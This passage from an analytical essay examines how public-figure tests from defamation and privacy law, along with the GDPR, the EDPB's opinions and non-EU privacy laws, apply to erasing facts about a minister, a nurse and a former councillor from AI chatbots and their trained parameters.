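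The limited-purpose category is still useful because it ties a public role to a subject. Gertz had served briefly on city housing committees, held posts in civic groups and published books, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that he was a private individual for this dispute. It looked at what he had done in the particular controversy, where he had only represented a client and had not spoken to the press. The court drew the subject more broadly for officials, because the public may take an interest in anything that touches on fitness for office, including dishonesty in private life. By that standard, even a false insurance claim would have been relevant while Reed was a councillor.

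The American and Strasbourg judges also disagree about method. In *Gertz* the court rejected case-by-case weighing because the results would be unpredictable. It also rejected a test based on whether the topic was of general interest, partly because judges would then have to decide which information matters to self-government, as Strasbourg judges do. A company handling thousands of requests has good reason to prefer fixed categories, though it would need them for facts as well as people.

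### What contextual integrity adds

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers another way to think about facts already on the web. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argues that privacy depends on whether information moves according to the norms of the setting it came from. Norms of appropriateness govern what people may reveal in a setting, and norms of distribution govern who may then receive it. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives a medical example, in which it is appropriate for a patient to discuss a physical condition with a doctor, but not a salary. In a later summary, Nissenbaum (2007) also lists people's roles and the principles of transmission, meaning the terms on which information passes between people.

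The nurse gave her number to the sports club so that other members could ring her about training. A simple split between public and private would class the number as public because it appears on a public page. On Nissenbaum's account, the chatbot breaks the terms on which she gave the number when it passes it to a stranger who has nothing to do with the club. The legal tests largely take for granted that information can still need protection when it is already online, and this account explains why.

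It can also separate two cases involving the same person and the same fact. Suppose the minister told parliament about her condition to explain a long absence. She meant voters to know, and a model that repeats it does little she wouldn't have expected. If a clinic employee instead leaked the diagnosis to a website, the page resulted from a breach of confidence, and each repetition extends that breach.

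Under Nissenbaum's theory, privacy depends on the norms of a setting, so a councillor who takes a bribe can't claim privacy just by expecting it to stay secret. Under the norms of public office, bribes should be exposed. But somebody has to work out what those norms are, which leads back to the courts' arguments about general interest. Questions to a chatbot also have no settled norms. The person asking about the nurse might be an old teammate or a stalker, and the model usually can't distinguish between them.

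Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that websites need rules of this kind because nobody can understand everything relevant when they agree to a privacy policy. The nurse had no policy to agree to, since she never dealt with the model's developer. Contextual integrity is probably most useful as a check on an answer reached by other means. If the role test suggests keeping a fact, it is worth asking how the fact reached the web.

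### A grid of roles and facts

The grid below, which no court has adopted, combines the tests above into starting points for deciding what a model may say about a named person.

| Person's role | Conduct in the role | Offences and dishonesty outside it | Health and family | Home address and private phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds public office | Keep: **Minister Keller's budget vote** | Usually keep | Withhold unless it affects the office: **Minister Keller's diagnosis** | Withhold |
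| Formerly held office | Keep: **Reed's council record** | Less reason to keep as time passes: **Reed's conviction, if unrelated to the council** | Withhold | Withhold |
| Regulated profession or business | Keep serious findings while the person practises | Keep only if serious and recent, or relevant to the work | Withhold | Withhold: **Nurse Keller's number** |
| Famous without office | Keep what the person is known for | Depends on seriousness and age | Withhold unless the person made it public | Withhold |
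| No public role | Does not arise | Withhold if old or minor | Withhold | Withhold |

The last column, for private phone numbers and home addresses, has the same answer in every row, so a company can remove these details without first deciding who is a public figure. That should settle many requests quickly. Conduct in a public role is nearly as simple. Most of the hard decisions concern health, family and offences outside the role, where the answer depends on the person's position and can change over time.

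The grid applies only to true facts. The court in *Gertz* observed that false statements of fact have no constitutional value in themselves, and US law tolerates some of them only so that publishers aren't too afraid of making honest mistakes. If a model invents a conviction for the nurse, it should be stopped whether or not nursing is a public role.

### Where the two questions get difficult

The Article 29 Working Party treats a substantial risk of stalking or identity theft as a strong reason to delist information, which seems to cover a minister's home address. But if the minister approved a new railway station that raised the value of her own house, the public needs to know that she owned property beside the station, though not the street number. Some public authorities also have a legal duty to publish personal details, for instance in electoral registers. Data protection authorities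 may respect that duty, but they can still require a search engine to delist those details.

Health is similar. Prince Rainier's illness was a matter of general interest because he was the reigning sovereign. If illness keeps the finance minister away from her work for six months, voters have a reason to know about the absence and who is doing her job, but less reason to know which disease she has. For both the house and the illness, the model could keep the less precise fact and drop the more precise one, although a removal tool may have trouble deleting one without the other.

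Politicians' relatives don't acquire a public role through the relationship alone. Caroline of Monaco was a public figure because of her own fame. For most relatives the two questions have clear answers, but some facts concern two people at once. If the minister's husband wins a contract from her ministry, the contract bears on how she uses her office, and no one can describe the conflict of interest without mentioning him. A model can keep that fact while withholding information about his health or his address. If he asks for the fact to be removed, his request should therefore not succeed just because he holds no office.

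People who are briefly in the news are harder to classify. In *Time, Inc. v. Firestone* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat a divorce as a public controversy just because it interested the public, although the Florida courts had called it a cause célèbre. The magazine had argued that the divorce's fame made it a public controversy, which would have made the wife a public figure. The Belgian driver got much less attention, in a single newspaper article. In both cases, the event may still be worth recording when the name no longer adds anything. People who keep giving interviews about the event have a weaker claim to anonymity, as the two people convicted of the actor's murder found.

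Online reviews of professionals mix opinion with fact. The data protection authorities don't necessarily require delisting because a comment is hurtful, but they are more likely to act when a false claim looks like a verified fact. They also consider whether the person still does the same job. If a patient writes that Nurse Keller was rude, a search engine shows the complaint as one reviewer's opinion. A model could state it as fact without mentioning the reviewer, which would make it less accurate and more damaging. Even a verified fact about a professional has to relate to the profession. The Belgian courts held that a driver's work as a doctor did not justify naming him twenty years later in an article about a road accident.

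The authorities lean towards removing information about people who were under 18 when it appeared. This applies even if the person is now an adult, so a forty-year-old can still invoke it against a newspaper story about a school prank. The authorities must also treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration. If a minister's teenage son once got into trouble at a party, his mother's office is a poor reason to keep his name attached to the story.

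A person's role can change after a developer has trained the model. In *Hurbain* the Strasbourg judges looked at how well known the driver was when he made his request, and noted that a public profile can fade and later return. Suppose the developer removes Reed's conviction from the parameters this year, and next year he stands for the council again. Voters would then have a much better reason to know about the conviction. A search engine can restore a delisted link within minutes, but a developer may have to train the fact back in. That is a reason to use output controls for facts whose relevance is likely to change, and to reserve permanent removal for facts like the nurse's number, which would stay private even if she entered parliament.

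The opposite problem arises when a person leaves office. A model trained while Reed was a councillor may keep describing him as one for as long as people use it. If he asks the company to correct this outdated statement, it can agree without deciding whether his past should stay public.

### Why fame is a poor test of a public role

A computer can measure fame, but fame is a poor way to decide what a model should forget. Suppose a developer kept everything about people whose Wikipedia articles had more than some number of page views, and removed everything about the rest. The model would keep some facts it should forget and lose some it should keep. Staufer sorted the people in WikiMem by their Wikipedia coverage, which is reasonable in an experiment on what models know.

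Many people with public roles are hardly known outside their town or profession. In *Gertz*, none of the prospective jurors had heard of Gertz, despite his books and his posts in civic and professional groups. The court took this as a sign that he was not a public figure, which made sense when the question was how easily he could answer a libel. But his obscurity would be a bad reason to delete the record of his work on the city's housing committees. English-language Wikipedia's guidelines presume that members of national and state legislatures merit an article, but not that local councillors do. Reed may therefore have no article, even though the people he governed have a legitimate interest in how he voted. The data protection authorities' list of public roles also includes doctors and other regulated professionals, very few of whom have an encyclopaedia entry.

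A threshold based on whether the model recognises a person would be even worse. Li's test of computer scientists showed that recognition is only loosely related to fame, and such a threshold would make a person's right to privacy depend on the model's training data.

People who never sought a public role, such as a crime victim or the wife in a widely reported divorce, may still receive a great deal of coverage. The European Court of Human Rights is more willing than the data protection authorities to treat fame as enough to make someone a public figure, but it then asks what the report is about, which page-view counts don't show. Wikidata records blood types as well as occupations, so even a well-sourced entry about a well-known person can contain facts unrelated to their public role.

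A lookup by name also fails for the two Anna Kellers. It would find the article about the minister and class the nurse as famous, so the nurse would lose protection. A developer would do better to start from records of who has held which office, such as election results, and match them to the individual by place and date as well as name. A search of such records would have found Reed and shown when he left the council, which no measure of fame reliably does.

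## Does the EU right to erasure reach a trained model?

If the nurse, the minister and Tomas Reed each ask a chatbot company to erase something, the tests for public figures help decide which facts should go. But the GDPR gives them a right to erasure from the model itself only if the model contains personal data. If a trained model holds only statistics about language, the company can store and run it without processing anyone's data, and the right to erasure in Article 17 does not apply to the model. European authorities have disagreed about whether trained models contain personal data.

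### Do the parameters contain personal data?

In July 2024 the data protection authority of Hamburg, in Germany, published a discussion paper arguing that large language models do not store personal data. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) summarises this argument and rejects it. In the authority's view, training turns text into abstract mathematical representations and probability weights, so the model learns only how pieces of words go together and does not memorise anyone's data. Denmark's authority had already compared models to statistical reports, which are not personal data if they contain only aggregated conclusions.

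In the Hamburg authority's view, a developer still needs a lawful reason to train on the nurse's data, and she can still make claims about a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but she can't demand a change to the parameters. That limit may make little practical difference to her if the chatbot runs only on the company's own servers, because a good filter would keep her number from strangers. It matters much more if the company has published the parameters, because users can then bypass the filter.

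Nolte and colleagues give four replies. First, information can be personal data however it is encoded. A photograph stored as a JPEG file is personal data even though nobody can read the file by eye. Second, a language model can answer questions about a named person, unlike a statistical report. Third, personal data don't have to be accurate, since a blurred picture may be enough to identify someone. Fourth, the researchers edited a fact about a person in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, changing the last name of the US president from Trump to Macron. The edited model answered "Macron" to the original prompt but still answered "Trump" when they asked about the president in a different way.

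The reply about questions is the strongest, because the GDPR asks what someone can find out about a person, whatever form the information takes.

The editing experiment shows that something in the parameters encoded the fact, but it proves less because it concerns one of the best-known people in the world. Nolte and colleagues also write that GPT has probably learned about anyone whose information was on a website, but the LMP2 tests on ordinary people don't support this.

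Ireland's authority asked for a common position in September 2024, because the national authorities had none. They answered together as the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it meets both of these conditions:

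- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant.

Both conditions must be judged against all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given factors such as cost, time and available technology. An authority may therefore expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

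The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", which makes the test very hard for a general-purpose language model to pass. Minister Keller alone could make a model fail, because a simple question is enough to obtain her birthplace and party. The EDPB also rules out anonymity for any model designed to answer questions about specific people with personal data from its training. A chatbot company that says it designed its model for general conversation would still need the model to pass the two-part test.

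Anonymity is a property of the whole model, so a model that isn't anonymous because it holds the minister's data may still hold nothing about the nurse. Her request concerns one phone number, and she still needs some reason to think the model holds it. The EDPB suggests that companies let people report apparent memorisation along with the prompts that produced it. The company can't simply deny that it holds personal data, because it must be able to show that it complies with the GDPR. If an authority can't confirm a claim of anonymity from the company's documents, it may find that the company has failed in that duty.

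The opinion guides the national authorities but does not bind the courts. Still, it fits models that can recite a famous person's date of birth better than the Hamburg argument does. The Hamburg argument is more persuasive for facts that a model only guesses. If a model guesses from the nurse's name that she is a woman, deleting her from the training data would not change the answer.

### The grounds for erasure and the right to object

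Even when a model contains personal data, people can have it erased only if one of the grounds in Article 17 applies. Three matter most here: the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose, the person has successfully objected to the processing, or the processing was unlawful. Withdrawing consent is another ground, but a developer that scrapes the web hasn't asked for consent.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, confirms that developers usually rely instead on what the GDPR calls legitimate interest. A company using this basis must have a real, lawful and clearly stated interest, such as building a chatbot. It must need the personal data to pursue that interest and have no less intrusive way to do so. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the company's interest.

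The nurse has a good argument on the last two conditions. A chatbot can learn to converse without her number, and the EDPB suggests replacing real names and email addresses with fake ones when their content doesn't matter for training. When weighing the interests, authorities should consider what people could reasonably expect, including whether they know their data are online, and the nurse may well have forgotten the club page. If the company fails either condition, its processing of her number was unlawful and she can ask for erasure on that ground.

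Article 21 gives her an easier route, because it lets people object whenever a company relies on legitimate interest. She has to give reasons that relate to her own situation, for instance that strangers keep ringing her. The company must then stop using the data unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests or needs the data for legal claims. A successful objection is a ground for erasure under Article 17. The nurse therefore doesn't have to prove that the training was illegal, and she wins if the arguments on both sides are equally good.

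Article 17 makes an exception to the extent that the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information. A model's users have a right to receive information, and its developer may have a right to provide it. The words "to the extent" allow a company to accept one part of a request and refuse another. If the minister asks the company to erase everything about her, it can erase her diagnosis but keep the information about her vote.

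The table shows how these rules apply to the three people if the model holds each fact and the developer relies on legitimate interest.

| Fact | Main ground for erasure | The company's best answer | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse Keller's phone number | Objection, and probably unlawful processing | Nothing of much weight | Erase |
| Minister Keller's budget vote | Objection | Voters need to know how she used her office | Keep |
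| Minister Keller's diagnosis | Unlawful processing of health data | She disclosed it herself, or it affects her office | Usually erase |
| Reed's conviction for defrauding the council | Objection | It is part of his record in office | Probably keep |
| Reed's conviction for an unrelated offence | Objection | The public once had an interest in it | Probably erase |

Article 10 gives Reed some extra help because it restricts the processing of data on criminal convictions to official authorities and cases that the law specifically permits. A chatbot company would need to identify such a law before it could weigh his interests. Newspapers can often rely on national exemptions for journalism, but the CJEU doubted in *Google Spain* that a search engine could do the same. A model that answers questions about Reed looks more like a search engine than a newspaper.

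These rules are harder to apply to facts a model invents. The EDPB accepts that a model may output inaccurate personal data it has inferred statistically. A false statement that Nurse Keller has a conviction is therefore still information about her, and she can invoke the GDPR's rules on accuracy and correction as well as erasure. Since the model may not store the false claim, the practical remedy is to stop the model from outputting it.

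### What would count as erasure?

The GDPR doesn't define erasure. A company that accepts the nurse's request could delete the club page from its training dataset, retrain the model without it, use an unlearning method on the existing model, or filter her number out of the model's answers.

Deleting the page from the dataset is the easiest of these. It protects her in future models, provided that the developer doesn't scrape the page again, but it doesn't change the current model. That hardly matters on the Hamburg view, because the model contained no personal data. On the EDPB's view, the request is unfinished if someone can still get the number out of the model.

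Nolte and colleagues note that the energy for retraining alone can cost several million dollars, so an authority is unlikely to demand it for one phone number. They are more open to cheaper methods, although they call unlearning largely unexplored and far from ready for use. They suggest that some providers may not have to remove data from the model if they filter its answers. This brings them close to Hamburg's practical conclusion, even though they argue that the model itself is personal data.

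France's data protection authority, the CNIL, is similarly practical in its February 2025 guidance on people's rights over AI systems. It favours retraining where this is proportionate, and a developer can retrain periodically to handle many requests at once. Otherwise, the CNIL accepts filters that the developer can show to be effective. It would rather these filters apply general rules against producing personal data than rely on a blacklist of people who have complained. This is sensible because a rule against giving out private phone numbers would protect the nurse without blocking the name she shares with the minister. The CNIL also accepts that cost or technical impossibility can sometimes justify refusing a request.

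The EDPB encourages companies to use filters, but it is less clear about whether a filter counts as erasure. It lists output filters, and techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" after training, among the measures a company can take to tip the balance of interests in its favour. The list also includes a waiting period between collecting the data and training on them, an unconditional opt-out, and erasure for people who have no ground under Article 17. These measures are voluntary, and the EDPB warns companies not to confuse them with what the law already requires.

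The EDPB also says that any assessment of anonymity should consider direct access to the model, which a filter does not prevent. An authority could reasonably decide that a strong filter protects the nurse well enough for now if the model is closed, but not if it is open.

Authorities can go much further when they find that a developer broke the law. They can impose a fine, temporarily limit the processing, or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. They must keep the measure proportionate by considering the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the volume of data, and whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible. They may also consider that the developer could retrain the model instead. Ordering a developer to destroy a model over a single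 phone number would clearly be disproportionate, but the order might be justified if the developer had deliberately trained on stolen medical files.

A request may also have to go to more than one company. If another firm downloads the model and builds a service on it, that firm is usually also a controller, with its own duties under the GDPR. The EDPB expects it to check whether the developer trained the model lawfully, and to check more carefully when the risk is greater. The nurse could ask this firm to filter its answers, but she can't rely on it to change the copies that others run. If a developer makes its model truly anonymous after unlawful training, the GDPR no longer applies to running that model, and the earlier breach doesn't make its later use unlawful.

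### Political opinions, religion and other sensitive facts

The GDPR prohibits processing special-category data, such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception in Article 9 applies. Legitimate interest isn't one of those exceptions. Taken literally, this makes the minister's party membership harder to process lawfully than the nurse's phone number, which is not special-category data.

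Any large web scrape used as training data contains sensitive data, such as the politics and religion of thousands of people. As the EDPB notes, the CJEU held in a 2023 case against Meta that if a company collects a mixed dataset in bulk and can't separate the items at the time, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban on processing sensitive data, unless an exception applies.

One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. The CJEU requires that the person intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public, so it isn't enough that the information is online. The minister clearly made her party affiliation public by standing for election under the party's name. The exception probably covers her religion too if she has spoken about it in speeches, but it doesn't apply if a journalist worked out her religion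 from where she got married.

The CJEU addressed the same problem for search engines in *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019). Four people had asked Google to remove links from the results for their names. One was a politician mocked in a satirical photomontage about an alleged affair, and another had worked as a spokesman for the Church of Scientology. The court held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to search engines, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, Google has to check a page for sensitive data only when someone asks it to remove a link. It may then keep the link only if an exception applies or if the link is strictly necessary for the public's freedom of information. The person's role in public life is part of that assessment.

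Two of the four cases concerned criminal proceedings, so the judgment is useful for Reed as well. The court told search engine operators to consider how serious the offence was, how the proceedings ended and how much time has passed. Even when a link stays, the operator must arrange the results to give an up-to-date picture of the person's legal position. A chatbot that mentions Reed's arrest but not the outcome of his trial would not meet that standard.

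Whether a developer can use this reasoning is still open. In the 2026 draft guidelines, the EDPB accepts that it can be relevant when a developer collects sensitive data incidentally while scraping. The developer must take measures to prevent the collection and spread of such data, and must examine its own case instead of assuming that the judgment covers it. The comparison with a search engine is also imperfect. Google can reasonably wait for a complaint because it can act on one quickly, but a developer may not be able to, which is an argument for expecting more of it beforehand.

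An article published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, argues that the useful distinction for AI is between public and non-public persons, rather than between sensitive and ordinary data. The argument has merit, because a model that refused to state a finance minister's party would be useless for discussing politics, while nobody loses anything if it can't state a nurse's. The distinction also protects ordinary people's phone numbers and addresses, which Article 9 doesn't cover. But it can't completely replace the distinction between sensitive and ordinary data, because the minister's diagnosis may still need protection even though the minister is a public figure.

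### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing several of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus, which consists of two separate laws. One amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows that this law was ready for adoption in June. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), it has been in force since July and postpones deadlines in the AI Act. Only the other law would amend the GDPR, and it is still a proposal.

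The Commission's version contained three changes that matter for erasure. It narrowed the definition of personal data. It added Article 88c, under which companies could rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, subject to safeguards that included an unconditional right to object. It also created an exception for sensitive data that remain in a dataset or model despite efforts to keep them out. If removing such data would take disproportionate effort, the company could keep them as long as it prevented them from appearing in the model's answers. Under this exception, a company could lawfully filter the minister's diagnosis out of answers instead of erasing it, which the current GDPR doesn't clearly allow.

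The new definition could have settled the argument about parameters. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that it was meant to exempt pseudonymised data from the GDPR, meaning data in which a code or similar device replaces the name. Nolte and colleagues regard personal data in a model's parameters as a form of pseudonymised data, so a developer could have used the new definition to argue that its model was exempt. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the change in a joint opinion in February 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, quotes the Supervisor's warning that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

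The national governments agreed with them and kept the existing definition in the position they settled on 21 October 2026, which they announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The dispute between Hamburg and the EDPB would therefore remain unresolved. The governments also kept the idea behind Article 88c, which is now Article 88bis. As Cornelißen explains, companies could process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Many developers already do this, but its legality has been contested, and the new article would settle the matter in their favour.

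The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the agreed text a "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026) and argues that AI companies' profits would generally override people's rights. The permission would cover people who were never customers of an AI company, and posts they wrote decades ago. The group also considers the safeguards empty because the text only refers to existing duties, such as honouring the right to object under Article 21.

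This criticism is partly convincing. Legitimate interest under Article 6 has always required weighing both sides, and Rudl describes Article 6 as the continuing legal basis, with a right to object. If the final law keeps that weighing, companies would not win automatically. But noyb is right that a reference to Article 21 adds nothing new. If that reference replaces the Commission's unconditional right to object, the nurse would be worse off than under the original proposal, because she would have to explain her situation and the company could still try to show compelling grounds.

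The main effect on erasure would be to weaken unlawful processing as a ground, because people would find it harder to argue that a developer had no legal basis for training on their data. More of them would have to rely on the right to object, so the wording of that right matters more than it seems to. The nurse would probably still succeed, but Reed might not if the company could cite a law favouring AI development to argue that its own grounds for processing are compelling.

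According to noyb, Germany supported the text, but Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The German objections he describes concern cookie rules, so Germany may have supported the part about AI but opposed the package as a whole.

The European Parliament has not yet adopted its own position, which both Rudl and Cornelißen expect in February 2027. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft in June. The draft largely preserves safeguards for people's rights over their data, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the political camps were still far apart in early October. Opposition extends beyond campaigners. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal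 could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) describes a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, in which 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent.

Once Parliament has a position, it will negotiate the final text with the Council and the Commission, so any of these provisions could still change. A company that receives the nurse's request this winter must answer it under the current GDPR, normally within a month.

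## How do laws outside the EU draw the line?

Many laws outside the EU don't require a company to weigh privacy against the public interest for each fact. Some exempt data from public sources, some limit how a company may use information that is already public, and some give extra protection to people in certain jobs. The nurse and Tomas Reed could therefore get different answers in different places. The comparisons below assume they live where each law applies.

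### Where the information came from

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets residents ask businesses to delete their personal information, but that term excludes "publicly available" information. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 435* (2026), an analysis of a bill to narrow the exclusion, lists three categories:

- information lawfully available from government records
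- information that a business has a reasonable basis to believe is lawfully public, either through the person or through widely distributed media
- information that the person gave to someone who then made it available, unless the person had restricted it to a specific audience

The act also excludes lawfully obtained, truthful information on a matter of public concern.

Reed's conviction is almost certainly outside the CCPA, because it is in court records and a newspaper archive, and the act's exclusions have no time limit. Whether he defrauded the council or made an unrelated false insurance claim matters in the EU, but not under the CCPA's exclusion for government records.

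The nurse's number is a closer case. She didn't publish it, and a sports club's page is hardly widely distributed media. But she gave the number to the club, which put it online, so a company could rely on the third category. She could reply that she gave it only so that members could call her. The California Legislature's *SB 435* (2026) would have deleted this category. Consumer Reports told a legislative committee that the category could cover almost anything people tell a company, since they often have no standard way to forbid resharing. The bill's business opponents wanted to keep the category, and one of their examples was a professional association's public member directory, which is similar to the club's page. The bill was held back in committee on 13 August 2026.

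The nurse faces a second obstacle. According to the California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*, the right to delete covers information that a business collected from the person making the request. A developer that scraped the club page collected her number from the club, so her deletion request would probably fail even if the number counted as personal information. The Attorney General's summary lists no such limit on the right to correct inaccurate information, so that right would be more useful to her if a model generated a false claim that she had a conviction.

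Protection under India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 also depends on the source, but who published the information matters more. Section 3 exempts data that people made public themselves, or caused to be made public, and data that someone else was legally required to publish. The nurse's number would normally stay protected, because the club published it without being required to. Reed's conviction might be exempt if the developer copied it from a court that had to publish its judgments, but not if it came from the newspaper.

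A training collection may contain both copies, and the parameters don't record which page the model learned the fact from. A test based on the source therefore works much better for a database than for a trained model. India's right to erasure also covers only data that a company processes with the person's consent, so the nurse would have to argue that the developer had no lawful basis for using her number. The act's main duties start in May 2027, under the timetable the Indian government set in November 2025.

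### Personal information inside an AI system

California has partly addressed the question that divided Hamburg's authority and the EDPB. AB 1008, which the governor signed in September 2024, amended the CCPA to specify that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation* (Mahoney, 2024), a memo by California's privacy agency, describes this as emphasizing existing law. The technology trade group CCIA (2024) opposed the wording as inaccurate and complained that the bill didn't define "AI systems".

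The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008* describes an earlier draft that went further, with two provisions that are not in the current law. The first named "the model weights of artificial neural networks". Under the second, information that companies gathered by mass scraping would not have counted as publicly available. The second would have helped the nurse more, because the developer could no longer have relied on the club's decision to publish.

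Francis, Do and Gray note in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that a "system" can include the interface and filters around a model, so the final wording of California's law doesn't establish that the parameters themselves contain personal information. They also cite a legislative analysis suggesting four ways to comply with a deletion request: filter the system's inputs and outputs, exclude the person's information from the training data, fine-tune the model, or change its parameters directly. A filter alone might therefore be enough in California, but the company may have to keep the nurse's number so that the filter can recognise it.

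AB 1008 concerns the format of information and does not change the exclusions. If Reed's conviction is publicly available in paper records, it is still publicly available when a chatbot repeats it.

### How the company uses it

California also once had a test based on use. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the original 2018 act did not treat government records as publicly available if a business used them for a purpose incompatible with the government's purpose in keeping them. Reed could have argued that courts open their records to let people scrutinise justice, not to let companies build profiles of former defendants. The legislature removed this condition in 2019.

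Canada's federal rules still contain a similar condition. The Regulations Specifying Publicly Available Information let companies use a few kinds of public information without consent. Court records qualify only if the use relates directly to the purpose for which the information appears in them. Newspapers and other publications qualify only if the person provided the information. Reed presumably didn't give the newspaper the information about his conviction, and the nurse's club page doesn't clearly fit any category, so a chatbot company would probably need consent or another exception in both cases. In a 2023 joint statement on scraping, Canada's privacy commissioner, the UK's regulator and others warned that publicly accessible personal information is still subject to privacy law in most places.

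This approach can also conflict with freedom of expression. In a 2025 case brought by the face recognition company Clearview AI, an Alberta court found the province's similar rule on publications too narrow.

Article 27 of China's Personal Information Protection Law allows companies to process information that people disclosed themselves, or that became public lawfully, within a "reasonable" scope. The person can refuse, and the company needs consent if the processing would have a major effect on the person's rights and interests. The nurse could therefore refuse without proving harm. Reed could try the same, though a separate provision permits reasonable processing for news reporting and similar activities in the public interest. Under Article 47, if deletion is technically difficult, the company must stop processing the information except to store and secure it. An output filter might not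 meet this requirement, because the model still computes its answers with the parameters that contain the fact.

### When a public role brings more protection

European courts usually expect people in public roles to tolerate more disclosure, and the categories in *Gertz* likewise make it harder for public figures to win defamation suits. American laws on home addresses, however, often give public officials more protection than private people. Under the CCPA, a home address is often publicly available because it appears in property records. But the California Attorney General explains that public officials, law enforcement officers and participants in the Safe at Home programme can ask websites not to post theirs. Safe at Home is for people such as stalking victims, and it also admits reproductive health workers. If Minister Keller held office in California, she could use this rule for her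 home address. The nurse could use it only if she qualified for Safe at Home, and the rule wouldn't cover her phone number.

New Jersey has a stronger version called Daniel's Law, which lets police, judges, prosecutors and their immediate families ask businesses not to disclose their home addresses or unpublished phone numbers (Bloomberg Law, *New Jersey Daniel's Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit*, 2026). The state passed it after a lawyer found a federal judge's address and killed her son at her home in 2020. These laws protect officials because their work makes them targets, which is a good reason to treat an address differently from a voting record. But a law based only on public office would not help the nurse, who may have a stalker too.

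### What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits all of these laws, because a duty to remove a true fact can restrict speech. The case closest to Reed's is *Gates v. Discovery Communications*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2004. Steve Gates was convicted in 1992 as an accessory after the fact, for helping someone involved in a contract killing once it was over. He served three years, lived quietly afterwards and obtained a certificate of rehabilitation. In 2001 a television documentary named him and showed his photograph. The court held that he could not sue for invasion of privacy, because the producers had taken the information from public court records.

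California's position used to be closer to Strasbourg's. In 1971 the same court allowed a man to sue a magazine for reporting that he had hijacked a truck eleven years earlier. It reasoned that past crimes may be newsworthy, but that naming the offender usually serves little independent public purpose. The court later abandoned this approach for information from public court records because of U.S. Supreme Court rulings. Under those rulings, a state can't punish a newspaper for publishing lawfully obtained, truthful information about a matter of public significance unless the punishment serves an interest "of the highest order". One reason is that the government can usually protect a secret by not releasing it.

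Gates and the Belgian driver in *Hurbain* had both been formally rehabilitated, but only the driver got his name removed. *Free to Tell the Truth About People's Past Crimes* (2004), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, defends the American result, arguing that the government shouldn't decide whether an old crime still matters when people judge someone. That argument is persuasive for a former councillor's fraud, which voters may reasonably consider relevant decades later. It has little force for a phone number, since nobody needs one to judge the nurse's character.

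The U.S. Supreme Court has deliberately left open the possibility that states can punish some truthful publications, so a narrow law on phone numbers may be allowed. West Virginia's version of Daniel's Law was not narrow enough. Smalley (2026), in *Court strikes down West Virginia law barring disclosure*, reports that a federal appeals court held it unconstitutional on 27 October 2026. The law restricted speech because of its content, let officials sue data brokers without first asking them to remove anything, and didn't require proof that a broker had known it was acting unlawfully.

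New Jersey's law does require a request first, but it may also be struck down. Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* reports that the state's highest court found the law does not require proof of a defendant's state of mind, and that First Amendment experts think this finding probably doomed the law. A federal appeals court was still considering the challenge in September. The privacy group EPIC (2025) has urged that court to uphold the law and to recognise that not all data protection laws are unconstitutional.

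These cases concern newspapers, broadcasters and data brokers, so they don't settle whether a chatbot's answers, or the facts in its parameters, have the same protection. They also restrict only what governments can require, so a company can still choose to remove Reed's conviction or the nurse's number.

### Data brokers and models built on misused data

California's Delete Act closes part of the gap the nurse faces under the CCPA. It covers data brokers, businesses that collect and sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) describes a state platform that sends one deletion request to over 600 brokers, and 325,000 people had signed up by July. Since 1 August 2026, brokers must download the requests, which contain scrambled personal details, and compare them with their records. If a record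 matches, they must delete the person's information, apart from exempt material such as public records. If the details match several people, as they might for the two Anna Kellers, the broker may keep the data but can't sell or share them.

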